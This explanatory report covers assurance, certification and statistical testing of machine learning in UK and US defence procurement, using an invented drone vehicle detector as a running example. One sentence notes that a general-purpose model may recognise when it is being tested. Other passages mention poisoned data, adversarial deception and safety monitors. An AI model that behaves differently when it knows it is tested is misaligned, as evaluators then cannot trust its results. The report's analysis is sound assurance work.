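# Assurance and certification of machine learning in military and defence procurement

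## What assurance and certification mean in defence buying

Armed forces buy equipment that can kill its users when it fails, so they have to decide in advance whether it is good enough to rely on. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required in a stated use. Certification is narrower. It is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system, process or organisation meets a stated standard. A certified system gives its users little assurance if the standard does not cover the way it fails, and there can be good evidence for a system even when no standard for it exists. For systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that developers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, buyers mostly have to rely on assurance without certification.

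### The terms, applied to flight software

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide for non-specialists from the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), defines verification by the question "did we build the thing right?" and validation by the question "did we build the right thing?" For example, the software that moves a fast jet's control surfaces might have a written requirement to limit how far the elevators can move above a certain speed. Engineers do verification when they check that the code enforces this limit, and validation when they check that the limit is sensible. If the limit prevents a pilot from pulling out of a dive, that is a validation failure, even if the software passed every verification check.

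Testing means running the software, on a laboratory rig or in the air, to gather data. Evaluation means judging what the data mean for a decision. For example, testers might record forty clean landings in calm air, and evaluators would then judge whether those landings justify sending squadron pilots to land on a ship. Defence writers refer to test, evaluation, verification and validation together as TEVV.

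Much of this work happens in simulators, because it would be dangerous to find out in flight how the software responds when both engines stop. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulator is faithful enough for one stated purpose, so a simulator accredited for engine failures would need separate accreditation for icing. The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, now applies the term to a model's training data too.

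A civil regulator certifies the aircraft as a whole rather than its flight software separately. As part of the evidence, it accepts that the developers followed DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have, from E (no effect on safety) to A (loss of the aircraft), with more requirements at each higher level. Flight-control software is normally level A.

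DO-178C mostly requires evidence about how people developed the software. Dstl calls this process-based assurance, as opposed to product-based assurance, which comes from examining the finished item. Aviation relies on process because the usual civil target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flying hours, a rate too low for any test programme to measure. Tests still matter, but they supplement a record that shows where every piece of the code came from. Machine learning damages that record, so more tests alone would not solve the problem.

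### Who tests, who judges and who signs

A defence ministry often approves the aircraft it specifies, buys and flies, whereas in civil aviation the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator are separate organisations. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation, excludes military aircraft from its rules, and civil regulators would have little to offer on releasing weapons or flying through air defences. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing some of the evidence. Delay carries a risk that civil regulators rarely face, because troops may be going without the equipment. Dstl counts using a system too late as a failure, as well as using it too soon.

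Armed forces have therefore had to create independence within their own organisations. They separate testers from the managers who have a schedule to keep, and they name an official, the risk owner, who accepts whatever risk remains after mitigation. In 1983 the US Congress went further and created an operational test director who reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting tenders, selecting a bid, managing the contract and delivery, and review. Testing and acceptance fall within contract and delivery. The jet's software and the evidence about it pass through roughly these phases,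 though their names and boundaries differ between countries.

| Stage | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Who carries the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | Military users and analysts | Requirements and investment boards | The ministry, which may be asking for the wrong thing |
| Contract | Bidders, with proposals and earlier results | The procurement agency | Supplier and ministry, as the contract divides it |
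| Developmental testing (to find faults during design) | The supplier's engineers and government test teams | The programme office | The programme manager |
| Operational testing (by real users in realistic conditions) | Service personnel and their test organisation | Evaluators independent of the programme | The official who decides on fielding |
| Acceptance | The supplier and the programme office | Certifying authorities and safety staff | The risk owner |
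| Service | Operating units, maintainers and the supplier | Engineering and safety staff | The risk owner and the operating commander |

A single aircraft may need certifications from several authorities. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, lists separate certifications for safety, for cybersecurity and software assurance, and for the ability to work with other forces' systems. Aircraft also need airworthiness certification, and autonomous weapons need a special approval. Each covers only part of what matters about the system, and none certifies that the machine learning in it is sound.

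The whole sequence suits hardware. Goussac and Boulanin recall that planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. British purchases follow the CADMID cycle (concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service, disposal). According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, the MOD used to take an average of six and a half years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. Since April 2026 it has offered a three-month lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. The lane lets the MOD buy faster but does not give AI its own acquisition pathway, so the assumptions made for hardware still apply.

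### How a learned model comes to exist

To build software that finds vehicles in an army's drone footage, for example, developers collect many thousands of images, and people label them by drawing a box round each vehicle. The developers then choose a type of model, usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters are arbitrary, and so are the model's answers. A training program repeatedly feeds in images, compares the output with the labels, scores the error with a formula called the loss function, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

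A model can learn the quirks of its training images instead of the task, a fault known as overfitting, so the developers hold back some labelled images and check progress on those. When the scores stop improving, they freeze the model's numerical parameters and run a last test on images that played no part in training. The product contains the frozen parameters and the code that uses them. Vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters and large language models billions, and the parameters generally have no plain meaning.

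Other models learn without labels, or by trial and error guided by a reward. Learning distinguishes all these models from older kinds of AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. The Department of Defense treats those older kinds as ordinary software that raises no new problem for testers.

### Four assumptions under strain

Ordinary software assurance assumes that an auditor can trace requirements to code. Engineers break the rule about the elevators into smaller requirements until each is precise enough to program, and they keep a record that links the top requirement to the line of code in both directions. The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the binding policy also known as JSP 936, says that with machine learning this trail is often lost at the low-level requirements, which describe how the software will do its job. No line of code in the vehicle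 detector corresponds to "recognise a tank under netting"; the nearest equivalent is the set of training pictures that show tanks under netting. As Dstl observes, a good part of the requirement ends up in the data, imprecisely, and some of it belongs in the loss function, because some mistakes, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, should be penalised more than others. The developers can still test whether the detector finds tanks, but they lose the chain that let them build a conclusion about the whole system from small, easily checked facts.

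Testers also rely on a system behaving predictably between the points they test. Goussac and Boulanin attribute this to determinism, meaning that aircraft and missiles give predictable outputs for the same inputs and conditions, and acceptance tests depend on this. Determinism does not fully explain it, because a vehicle detector that is no longer being trained is normally deterministic too, yet its answer can change when an image has slightly more haze. The Department of Defense cites sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason for its view that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

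Ordinary software can also change behaviour suddenly, but programmers write those changes into the code as conditions, so a tester can find each one and test both sides of it. In a neural network, the boundaries arise from all the parameters acting together, and testers cannot simply read them off. Passing a test on one input is therefore weaker evidence about similar inputs, and testers have to sample more densely to learn the same amount. Mathematical proof might cover the inputs that testing misses. The guidebook recommends such formal methods in its opening summary, but says much later that applying them to machine learning "remains largely a research area".

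Another assumption is that the product stays fixed. Developers may retrain the model on new data, and because retraining can shift any of the parameters, testers cannot check only the part that changed, as they might with a repaired module of ordinary code. Conditions can also change. If the enemy repaints its vehicles or the season changes, a detector can start to miss things even though its parameters have not changed since acceptance. CSIS warns that a system which tested well can fail six months into operational use. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously through the cloud, so the buyer never receives a finished product to accept. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, was already arguing in the 1980s that complex software does not suit a fixed sequence of specify, build and deliver. With machine learning, someone must also judge which revised models, and which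 new uses of an old one, need validating again, and the Department of Defense expects this to burden accreditation.

Finally, the buyer assumes that the supplier can explain the product. When flight software fails a test, an engineer finds the faulty line, corrects it and can say why the correction works. When the vehicle detector fails, the supplier may only be able to guess at the cause, and Dstl notes that it can be hard to know how to change the algorithm. Adding training images of the kind that failed may fix the fault, but it may also make the detector worse at something else. Most AI developers also build on commercial or open-source tools, libraries and data, which the MOD accepts it cannot assure to the same degree as software written to order.

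Designers can reduce the confidence needed in a learned component by adding a conventional monitor, built and checked in the traditional way, that takes over when the model's output looks unsafe. Both Dstl and the Department of Defense describe such designs. They work best where a safe fallback exists, such as stopping a ground vehicle. A jet cannot stop in flight, and a tool that advises an analyst has no obvious safe state. The monitor and the switch between it and the model also need testing, so the buyer may end up with a combination that is as hard to test as the learned component was.

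### Two traditions, and no general certificate

American practice relies mainly on staged testing and independent reporting. Government teams test during design, users test in realistic conditions, and an office outside the programme reports the results. British practice relies mainly on an argued case. The project team assembles its evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system has a stated property in a stated use. If the property is safety, this is called a safety case. A risk owner then accepts or rejects the case. The difference is one of emphasis, because the MOD also requires testing across the conditions of use, and American guidance allows an "assurance package" that draws on more than tests.

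Machine learning weakens independent tests and argued cases in different ways. An independent test result is hard to dispute, but it applies only to the version and conditions tested, and the Department of Defense admits that the features of machine learning undermine the ability to generalise from particular tests. An argued case can use any kind of evidence, including evidence about the training data or the human performance that the AI replaces. This makes it easier to adapt but also easier to abuse, because readers need some shared sense of what a good argument looks like to judge it. In 2021 Dstl wrote that recognised good practice for AI was not yet available and that teams had to argue case by case. Three years later the MOD described its directive as in many ways an "aiming point", with many of the supporting tools still in development.

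A general certificate would spare both countries some of this work, but as far as public documents show, no body has established one for military machine learning as of December 2026. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the completion date for the alliance's version, but the MOD still described it as under development in November 2024. In 2026, CSIS recommended that Britain add a defence layer to a civilian certification scheme that the government had not yet formalised.

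Civil aviation has far more practice at certifying software, but its first standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the European working group's page, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the US aviation regulator, describes a first issue that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. That issue goes only up to level C, which would exclude flight-control software, at level A.

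## Stating what a learned system must do, where, and from what data

A specification turns a military user's need into written statements that someone can check. Testers, safety engineers and approving officials all judge the system against it, so they can do their jobs well and still miss a mistake in the specification. For ordinary software it mostly describes functions, but for a learned model it must also describe the conditions of use and the training data, which determine most of what the model does. Engineers call the conditions of use the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the place, weather, sensor, target, user and task for which they design the system.

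The Department of Defense advises its staff to leave AI out of the military requirement, because using it is a design choice. For example, the requirement should be to find vehicles from the air, and designers can then decide whether a learned model is the best way to do it. The MOD wants major and higher-risk projects to record their reasons for using AI over other approaches.

### A specification for a vehicle detector

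Suppose an army wants to put a vehicle detector on a small surveillance drone to help an analyst on the ground who watches the video. This detector and its numbers are invented, but the MOD names object detection software for surveillance as an example of what its directive covers.

| Part of the specification | Drone detector |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Draw a box round each vehicle in live video and label it as a tank, another armoured vehicle or a truck |
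| User | A trained analyst, who checks every box before anyone acts on it |
| Sensor | One model of daylight colour camera on one model of drone |
| Place | Farmland, woodland and villages in northern Europe, without snow |
| Light and weather | Full daylight, sunny or overcast, with no rain or fog |
| Targets | Twelve listed vehicle types, in the open or partly under netting, at least 20 pixels long |
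| Performance inside the ODD | Find at least 90% of listed vehicles overall, and at least 80% in each combination of terrain and light; raise no more than two false alarms per flying hour |
| Decoys | Mark no more than one in five inflatable decoys as a real vehicle |
| Behaviour outside the ODD | Within two seconds, replace the boxes with a warning that the detector is unreliable, and keep the video running |

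The first six rows make up the ODD, and some of them depend on each other. A truck seven metres long spans 20 pixels only if each pixel covers 35 centimetres of ground or less, which limits how high the drone can fly with a given lens. Each limit makes the detector easier to assure but less useful. If the army excludes snow, it doesn't have to collect winter images, but it has no detector for part of the year.

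The performance targets are rates. Flight software that breaks its limit on the elevators even once is faulty, whereas everyone expects the detector to miss some vehicles. The MOD accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and it warns that ignoring this could needlessly throw away the gains from AI. The 80% floor prevents good results over farmland from hiding bad ones in villages. (How many test flights it takes to show 90% is a question of sample size.)

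The Department of Defense warns that a requirement for a detector to be "as good as a human analyst" is hard to define precisely, because it leaves open whether the system has to match the best analyst or the average one, and at their peak or on an ordinary day. The MOD does let teams argue that an AI carries no more risk than the people it replaces, so somebody may have to measure the analysts' performance anyway.

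The MOD's rules also require teams to demonstrate performance across the whole ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases, and safe behaviour on inputs from outside it. The SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, has a similar objective for autonomous systems, that inputs inconsistent with the training inputs "are tolerated". The drone can tolerate snow without finding tanks in it, as long as the analyst knows that the detector has stopped being reliable. Switching the boxes off without a warning would be worse than leaving them on, because an analyst could take a screen with no boxes for ground with no vehicles. The warning depends on something that can recognise snow, which the army must also specify and test.

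### From the requirement to the data

With machine learning, the trace from requirements to code often breaks at the low-level requirements. The MOD instead requires teams to show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. Engineers still trace the parts they can break down in the usual way, such as code that resizes an image or displays a warning.

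For a requirement to find tanks partly under netting, the team would have to write down how many images of netted tanks it needs, and with which nets, angles and backgrounds. It would also have to show that the loss function penalises a missed tank heavily enough. A reviewer then decides whether all this amounts to the original requirement. There is no formula for that decision, and the word "intent" leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

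*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, applies the draft civil aviation standard for machine learning to two hypothetical military systems. In one, a camera on a tanker aircraft finds the aircraft coming in to refuel, and the system must work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this requirement into four lighting conditions (sunny and cloudy, morning and afternoon), and then into a data requirement that each condition supply 25% of the images, which an auditor can check by counting them.

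Their other system, which is similar to the drone detector, is an infrared model on an unmanned aircraft that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and weapons. Its system requirement lists desert, mountains, cities, coast and forest. The data requirements one level down omit desert and call for equal shares of images from snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas. A dataset with no desert images could therefore meet every data requirement in the example and still fail the system requirement. The example is only illustrative, and the process includes a review that should catch this kind of omission. But the review relies on people comparing lists, and the omission would not be apparent from the trained model.

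### Rules for the data

The MOD and the Department of Defense both divide data by purpose, but they use the same words for different things.

| Purpose | MOD name | Department of Defense name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the model's parameters | Training data | Training data |
| Checking progress during development | Test data | Validation data |
| Judging the finished model | Verification data, held by a separate team | Test data, including independent sets for outside testers |

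A "test score" in the British sense is weaker evidence than one in the American sense, because it comes from images the developers used to decide when to stop training.

The MOD requires teams to produce three separate data sets, and recommends keeping them independent of one another. Video makes independence difficult because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If developers split the frames at random, the verification set will be full of near-copies of training images, and the detector will score well by having memorised them. The MOD also recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, with edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the ODD. For the drone, separate collection would mean different flights over different ground.

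The MOD also wants teams to show that their data have four properties:

- Relevant: the data suit the intended behaviour in the ODD. Photographs of tanks taken from the roadside would not help the drone much.
- Complete: they come from across the range of possible inputs. Three terrains, two kinds of light, twelve vehicle types, and netting or none give 144 combinations, and a million images could still leave some of them empty.
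- Balanced: rare classes may need more than their natural share, so that the model learns them properly.
- Accurate: labels and boxes are right, and the images come from sensors like the one on the drone.

The MOD uses "must" for compulsory rules and "should" for good practice. It requires separate datasets and recorded provenance, but only recommends independence between the datasets, the four properties, and validation of synthetic data. A project with unbalanced data could therefore comply, provided it could show that the data met the intent of the requirement.

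Provenance is a record of where each item of data came from and what happened to it between collection and training. One purpose is to keep out data that an enemy has planted. If developers gathered tank photographs from the internet, for example, an enemy could have posted some with misleading labels. The Department of Defense recommends a data card for each dataset, which records its source, original purpose, date, alterations and known limits. British practice is moving the same way. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of a handbook from the MOD's Defence AI Centre, lists data cards among the documents that developers need.

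The American guidebook covers much of the same material but organises it differently. Data verification checks whether the data are fit to train a model, meaning that they are correctly labelled, plentiful enough and free from poisoning. Data validation checks whether they suit the mission. Accreditation then approves them for a stated use, a separate step that the MOD's data rules do not contain. This step was still largely unimplemented in February 2025, when the Department of Defense had issued no official guidance on how to comply with it.

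The guidebook also says testers should know what happened at each step of data preparation, as developers clean, transform, normalise, augment and partition the data. Cleaning, for example, can remove outliers, which may include a blurred image of a tank half hidden by a net.

The MOD suggests over-representing rare classes, while the Department of Defense lists over-represented classes as a fault. It calls the result "giraffing", after models that were trained on too many pictures of giraffes and reported them where there were none. Both are right, because a detector trained on very few examples of a rare tank will miss it, and one trained on too many may report it where there is none. The practical solution is probably to over-represent the tank in training and then verify the model on images in realistic proportions.

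Synthetic images, made by simulation or by altering real ones, can fill gaps. The MOD advises teams to validate them according to what the AI can detect, because a model can pick up on features that people ignore. For example, a rendered tank may look perfect to an officer but have slightly sharper edges than any real tank, and the model may learn to rely on those edges. The Department of Defense suggests comparing real and synthetic images using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. If the two sets vary in very different ways, the generator probably has a flaw. Similar variation does not show that the synthetic images are sound, since nobody knows in advance which features the model will rely on.

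### The military delta

The military delta is the gap between the civil conditions for which a company built and tested a product and the conditions of war. The supplier may already sell its detector to road authorities for counting traffic, with years of good results. But unlike motorists passing a traffic camera, tank crews hide from drones, and they also burn, bury and disguise their vehicles.

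Aviation has long dealt with a milder form of this gap. The US Air Force (USAF) accepts a civil certificate for an aircraft type when the planned military configuration, usage and operating environment are consistent with it. The traffic counter would fail on usage and environment, however well it had performed on motorways.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions and explosives, notes that no military-specific standard exists for developing such software. Suppliers propose a civil standard they know, such as DO-178C, and explain how they will resolve "any deltas" between it and the MOD's own safety standard. This process can resolve differences between the two standards, but moving a system from motorways to a battlefield requires new evidence.

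Civil standards also grade software by the harm it can do to the aircraft and the people on board. De Cacqueray and colleagues assign their target recogniser to level E, the lowest, because a human makes the decisions and a failure has no safety effect. This grading does not account for soldiers who may die if the recogniser misses a tank column. They still recommend the full learning process for the sake of the mission, but level E would not require a supplier to follow it.

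The largest difference between civilian and military use is the presence of an enemy. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on moving civilian research into software-defined defence, contrasts benign test conditions with an adversary who is trying to break the component. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that the adversary may use its own AI to deceive the system. Such an adversary undermines any performance target stated as an average. A detector that misses 10% of vehicles in ordinary conditions could miss nearly all of them once the enemy learns which paint, netting or parking spot causes the misses. The MOD requires security analyses to cover misleading inputs and poisoned data. De Cacqueray and colleagues put decoys in 10% of their general images and 40% of those for testing robustness,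 which helps against the kinds of decoy the engineers anticipated.

War also makes data scarce. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* observes that supervised learning assumes comprehensive and representative training data, and that this assumption rarely holds in defence. An army can easily photograph its own trucks, but it may have only a few dozen ground-level pictures of the enemy's newest tank, clean and on parade. If better images exist, they may be secret. De Cacqueray and colleagues note that a customer who cannot share operational details may leave the supplier with an incomplete or wrong operational design domain. They suggest involving the customer in the training and using more synthetic data. In their refuelling example, however, the same simulator supplies both training images and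 test scenarios, so a flaw in how it draws aircraft could affect both and go unnoticed.

### Meeting the specification and missing the mission

A supplier will work towards whatever number the contract rewards. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical alarm whose developers earn an incentive for a high probability of detection. They then penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms multiply, possibly until the device is unusable. Standard scores can also hide poor performance. De Cacqueray and colleagues set their target as a mean over all classes, so good results on trucks could offset bad ones on missile launchers.

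A score also depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a detector raises the alarm on 90% of images that contain a vehicle and on 1% of those that do not. Under the Airbus quotas, 84% of images contain a target. Out of 1,000 such images, the detector would raise 756 correct alarms and about 2 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 99.8%. On a patrol where one image in 1,000 contains a vehicle, the same detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 images, and its precision would fall to about 8%. The drone's specification therefore uses false alarms per flying hour, which testers can measure on ordinary flights and an analyst can judge to be tolerable or not.

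Better metrics do not help with conditions that nobody listed. Suppose the enemy starts welding steel cages over its tank turrets to keep off attack drones. The tank is one of the twelve listed types, the terrain is farmland and the sky is clear, so the detector is still inside its ODD and a check against the ODD would trigger no warning, even though no training image looks like this tank. The army can add caged tanks to the specification once it has seen some, but it then needs new images, a retrained model and new verification. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect military models to need such updates more often than civil ones, and think the draft civil standard may have to change to allow them.

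## How much testing supports how strong a claim

The drone's specification requires the detector to find at least 90% of listed vehicles. Testers can fly the drone over only a small fraction of the vehicles it will encounter, so they have to infer the detection rate for the rest from their results. Statistical methods support that inference if the trials are independent of each other and resemble the mission, but with machine learning both conditions often fail.

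### From a score to a claim

Suppose the detector misses a fraction p of all vehicles. If the trials are independent, the chance that it finds all n vehicles in a test is (1 − p)^n. When it finds them all, testers conventionally rule out any p that would give this result less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the largest p they cannot rule out, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This 95% confidence bound is roughly 3/n.

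| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
| --- | --- |
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 |
| Fails less than once in a billion | About 3 billion |

These figures apply only if the detector misses nothing. With one miss, testers need 46 vehicles to support the 90% requirement, and with five misses they need 103. Testers can also calculate an interval for the true miss rate. The upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few misses as they did, or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as many, or more. If the detector misses 5 vehicles out of 100, the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so a score of 95% does not show that it meets a 90% requirement. If it misses 50 out of 1,000, the score does show this, because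 the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%, below the 10% miss rate that the requirement allows.

A supplier with a good detector is also more likely to fail a small test. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding 29 vehicles in a row. It has a 59% chance of passing a test that uses 103 vehicles and permits up to five misses, so a fair test needs to be even larger.

The chance that the detector is good enough depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand as well as on the test results, so a 95% confidence bound does not mean that this chance is 95%. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in a test as it would in service, which is reasonable for a vehicle detector but may not be for a general-purpose model that can recognise when it is being tested.

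### Frames from the same flight

A drone's camera produces thousands of frames an hour, so large test sets are easy to collect. But if the detector misses a tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians measure how similar results within a flight are with a correlation, which is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if all frames from a flight give the same result. With m frames per flight, a total of n frames carries about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation) independent frames. If testers make 20 flights and take 50 frames from each, m is 50 and n is 1,000.

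For a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 frames are equivalent to 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39, independent frames. A test with no misses therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is under about 7%, whereas 1,000 independent frames would have supported 0.3%. The testers need more flights, not more frames from the same flights, because at this correlation 20 flights can never be equivalent to more than 40 independent frames.

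Published test sets have the same weakness. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, tested drone detectors on thermal video. The largest test set has 70,214 frames, but they come from only 60 video sequences. If the correlation within a sequence were also 0.5, the whole set would carry about as much information as 120 independent frames.

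### Conditions in the test and on the mission

Suppose a different detector finds 95% of vehicles in desert and 70% in forest. If 90% of the test takes place in desert, the detector will average 92.5% and meet a 90% requirement. If the army then sends it on a mission that is 40% desert and 60% forest, it will find only 80% of vehicles. A longer test with the original mix would not reveal the problem, because it would only narrow the interval around 92.5%. Testers can avoid this by reporting each condition separately, so planners can reweight the results for the mission they expect. The drone's specification also sets a floor of 80% for each combination of terrain and light, which this detector would fail to meet in forest.

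Reweighting only works for conditions that somebody has tested. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a study led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for labelling vehicles correctly and placing boxes around them accurately. The detector scored 86.6 on 190 photographs of seven of those types without camouflage. Its score fell to 56.8 on 303 photographs of the same seven types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

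The drop is far too large to be due to chance in training, since scores for camouflaged vehicles varied by only about two points over three training runs. But the scores could also depend on which photographs were chosen, and the three runs do not measure that effect. The team took the camouflaged photographs from the web, and some combinations of vehicle and camouflage had few examples. The two sets of photographs also show different scenes, so something other than camouflage may account for part of the drop.

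*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) avoids the last problem by simulating the same scenes in clear and bad weather, again for drone detectors. Snow lowered the score by 8.2 points on a lenient measure and by 12.2 on one that is stricter about the placement of the bounding box. Misses increased much more than false alarms did, so an operator would see no burst of false alarms to suggest that anything was wrong.

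Results on real thermal video vary even more. One of the detectors that Lenhard and colleagues trained missed 54% of drones in the test set from its own dataset, and 99.9% in a second dataset, recorded from the air in false colour with a different camera. Within its own dataset, it missed 12% over water and 68% in urban areas. By simple averaging, it would miss about 17% at a test site where the background was half open sky and half water. A buyer who tested it there would have a poor idea of how it would perform in a city.

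### Rare targets

When targets are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, as on the patrol where one image in 1,000 contained a vehicle. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of objects that are targets. With 95% detection, 1% false alarms and one target per 1,000 objects, the share is 8.7%. Raising detection to 100% would lift the share only to 9.1%, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% would lift it to 49%. To support a rate under 0.1%, testers would need 2,995 independent harmless objects without a single false alarm, so they have to spend much of the test on things that are not targets.

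Accuracy, the fraction of all answers that are correct, is especially misleading when the event to be detected is rare. The Department of Defense gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. In the drone-detection dataset where the detector missed 54% of drones, only 3% of its detections were false. That figure needs care because the dataset averages about one drone per frame, and a camera watching a mostly empty sky would have far more chances to raise a false alarm for each real drone.

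### Failure rates too low to test

Testing can readily show that a system meets a requirement to find 90% of vehicles, but it can't show that a flight-control system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, for reasons given in two papers from 1993.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

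The two NASA engineers also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six versions. If that trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive only one input a day, which could reach the same target after about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Vehicle detectors don't qualify for this exception. A computer can replay stored images much faster than a drone can film them, but the images must be independent, and nobody can speed up the flights that supply them.

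Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider what a reasonable observer should believe after seeing a system run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees the system run for t0 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t0 / (t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of another 9,000. An observer who gives the system an even chance of running for a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less believed it could do so before the test began.

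Neither paper shows that systems this reliable cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in 1990. People knew about this reliability only because very many switches had been in use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

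Both papers deal with ordinary software and assume that test inputs represent real use. That assumption is harder to defend for a learned model, so if anything their results are optimistic for machine learning.

### What can fill the gap

If a test cannot support a claim alone, evidence from earlier tests may make up the difference. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) describes research for the Pentagon's operational test director on combining results from different stages of testing. Its main example is the Stryker, an armoured vehicle with public data from both developmental and operational tests. Analysts can give earlier results less weight if the system or its surroundings have since changed. For example, if the drone detector had been tested on 200 vehicles in developmental tests and analysts gave those results a weight of a quarter,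 the 200 would count as 50.

It is hard to decide how much weight to give the old system's test results. Analysts can set the weight by judgement or estimate it from the data, but both methods assume that the old system is informative about the new one. A detector retrained since the earlier test may differ from the tested version in ways nobody has noticed. A supplier's track record is even weaker evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and there is no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes in ten projects.

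Simulation can supply millions of trials, including ones too dangerous to fly. A million simulated flights without a failure would support a failure rate under three in a million, but only inside the simulator. To apply that rate to real flights, testers have to show that the simulator matches them. If they make 30 representative live flights and all match the simulation, then by the same bound as before, up to 9.5% of real flights might still fail to match. That uncertainty is far larger than three in a million.

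Simulated flights also share the weakness of synthetic training images, since a model may respond to details that the simulator gets wrong. The Department of Defense has methods for validating simulations from a small amount of live data, but they cannot cover conditions where there is no live data and behaviour may be highly nonlinear, which are often the conditions testers wanted to simulate. Simulation is probably more useful for finding failures, which testers can then try to reproduce in the air, than for measuring how rare they are.

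Formal methods avoid sampling because a proof covers every input in a stated range. They have worked on small networks, and the Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of one with 10,000 neurons. Most of these methods assume exact arithmetic, but learned models often run on low-precision approximations, so a proof may not quite apply to the deployed software.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. An engineer can state that the detector's answer must not change when every pixel in a given image changes by up to 1%, and a tool might prove this for a small enough network, but nobody can define in terms of pixels what a tank under netting looks like. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the world.

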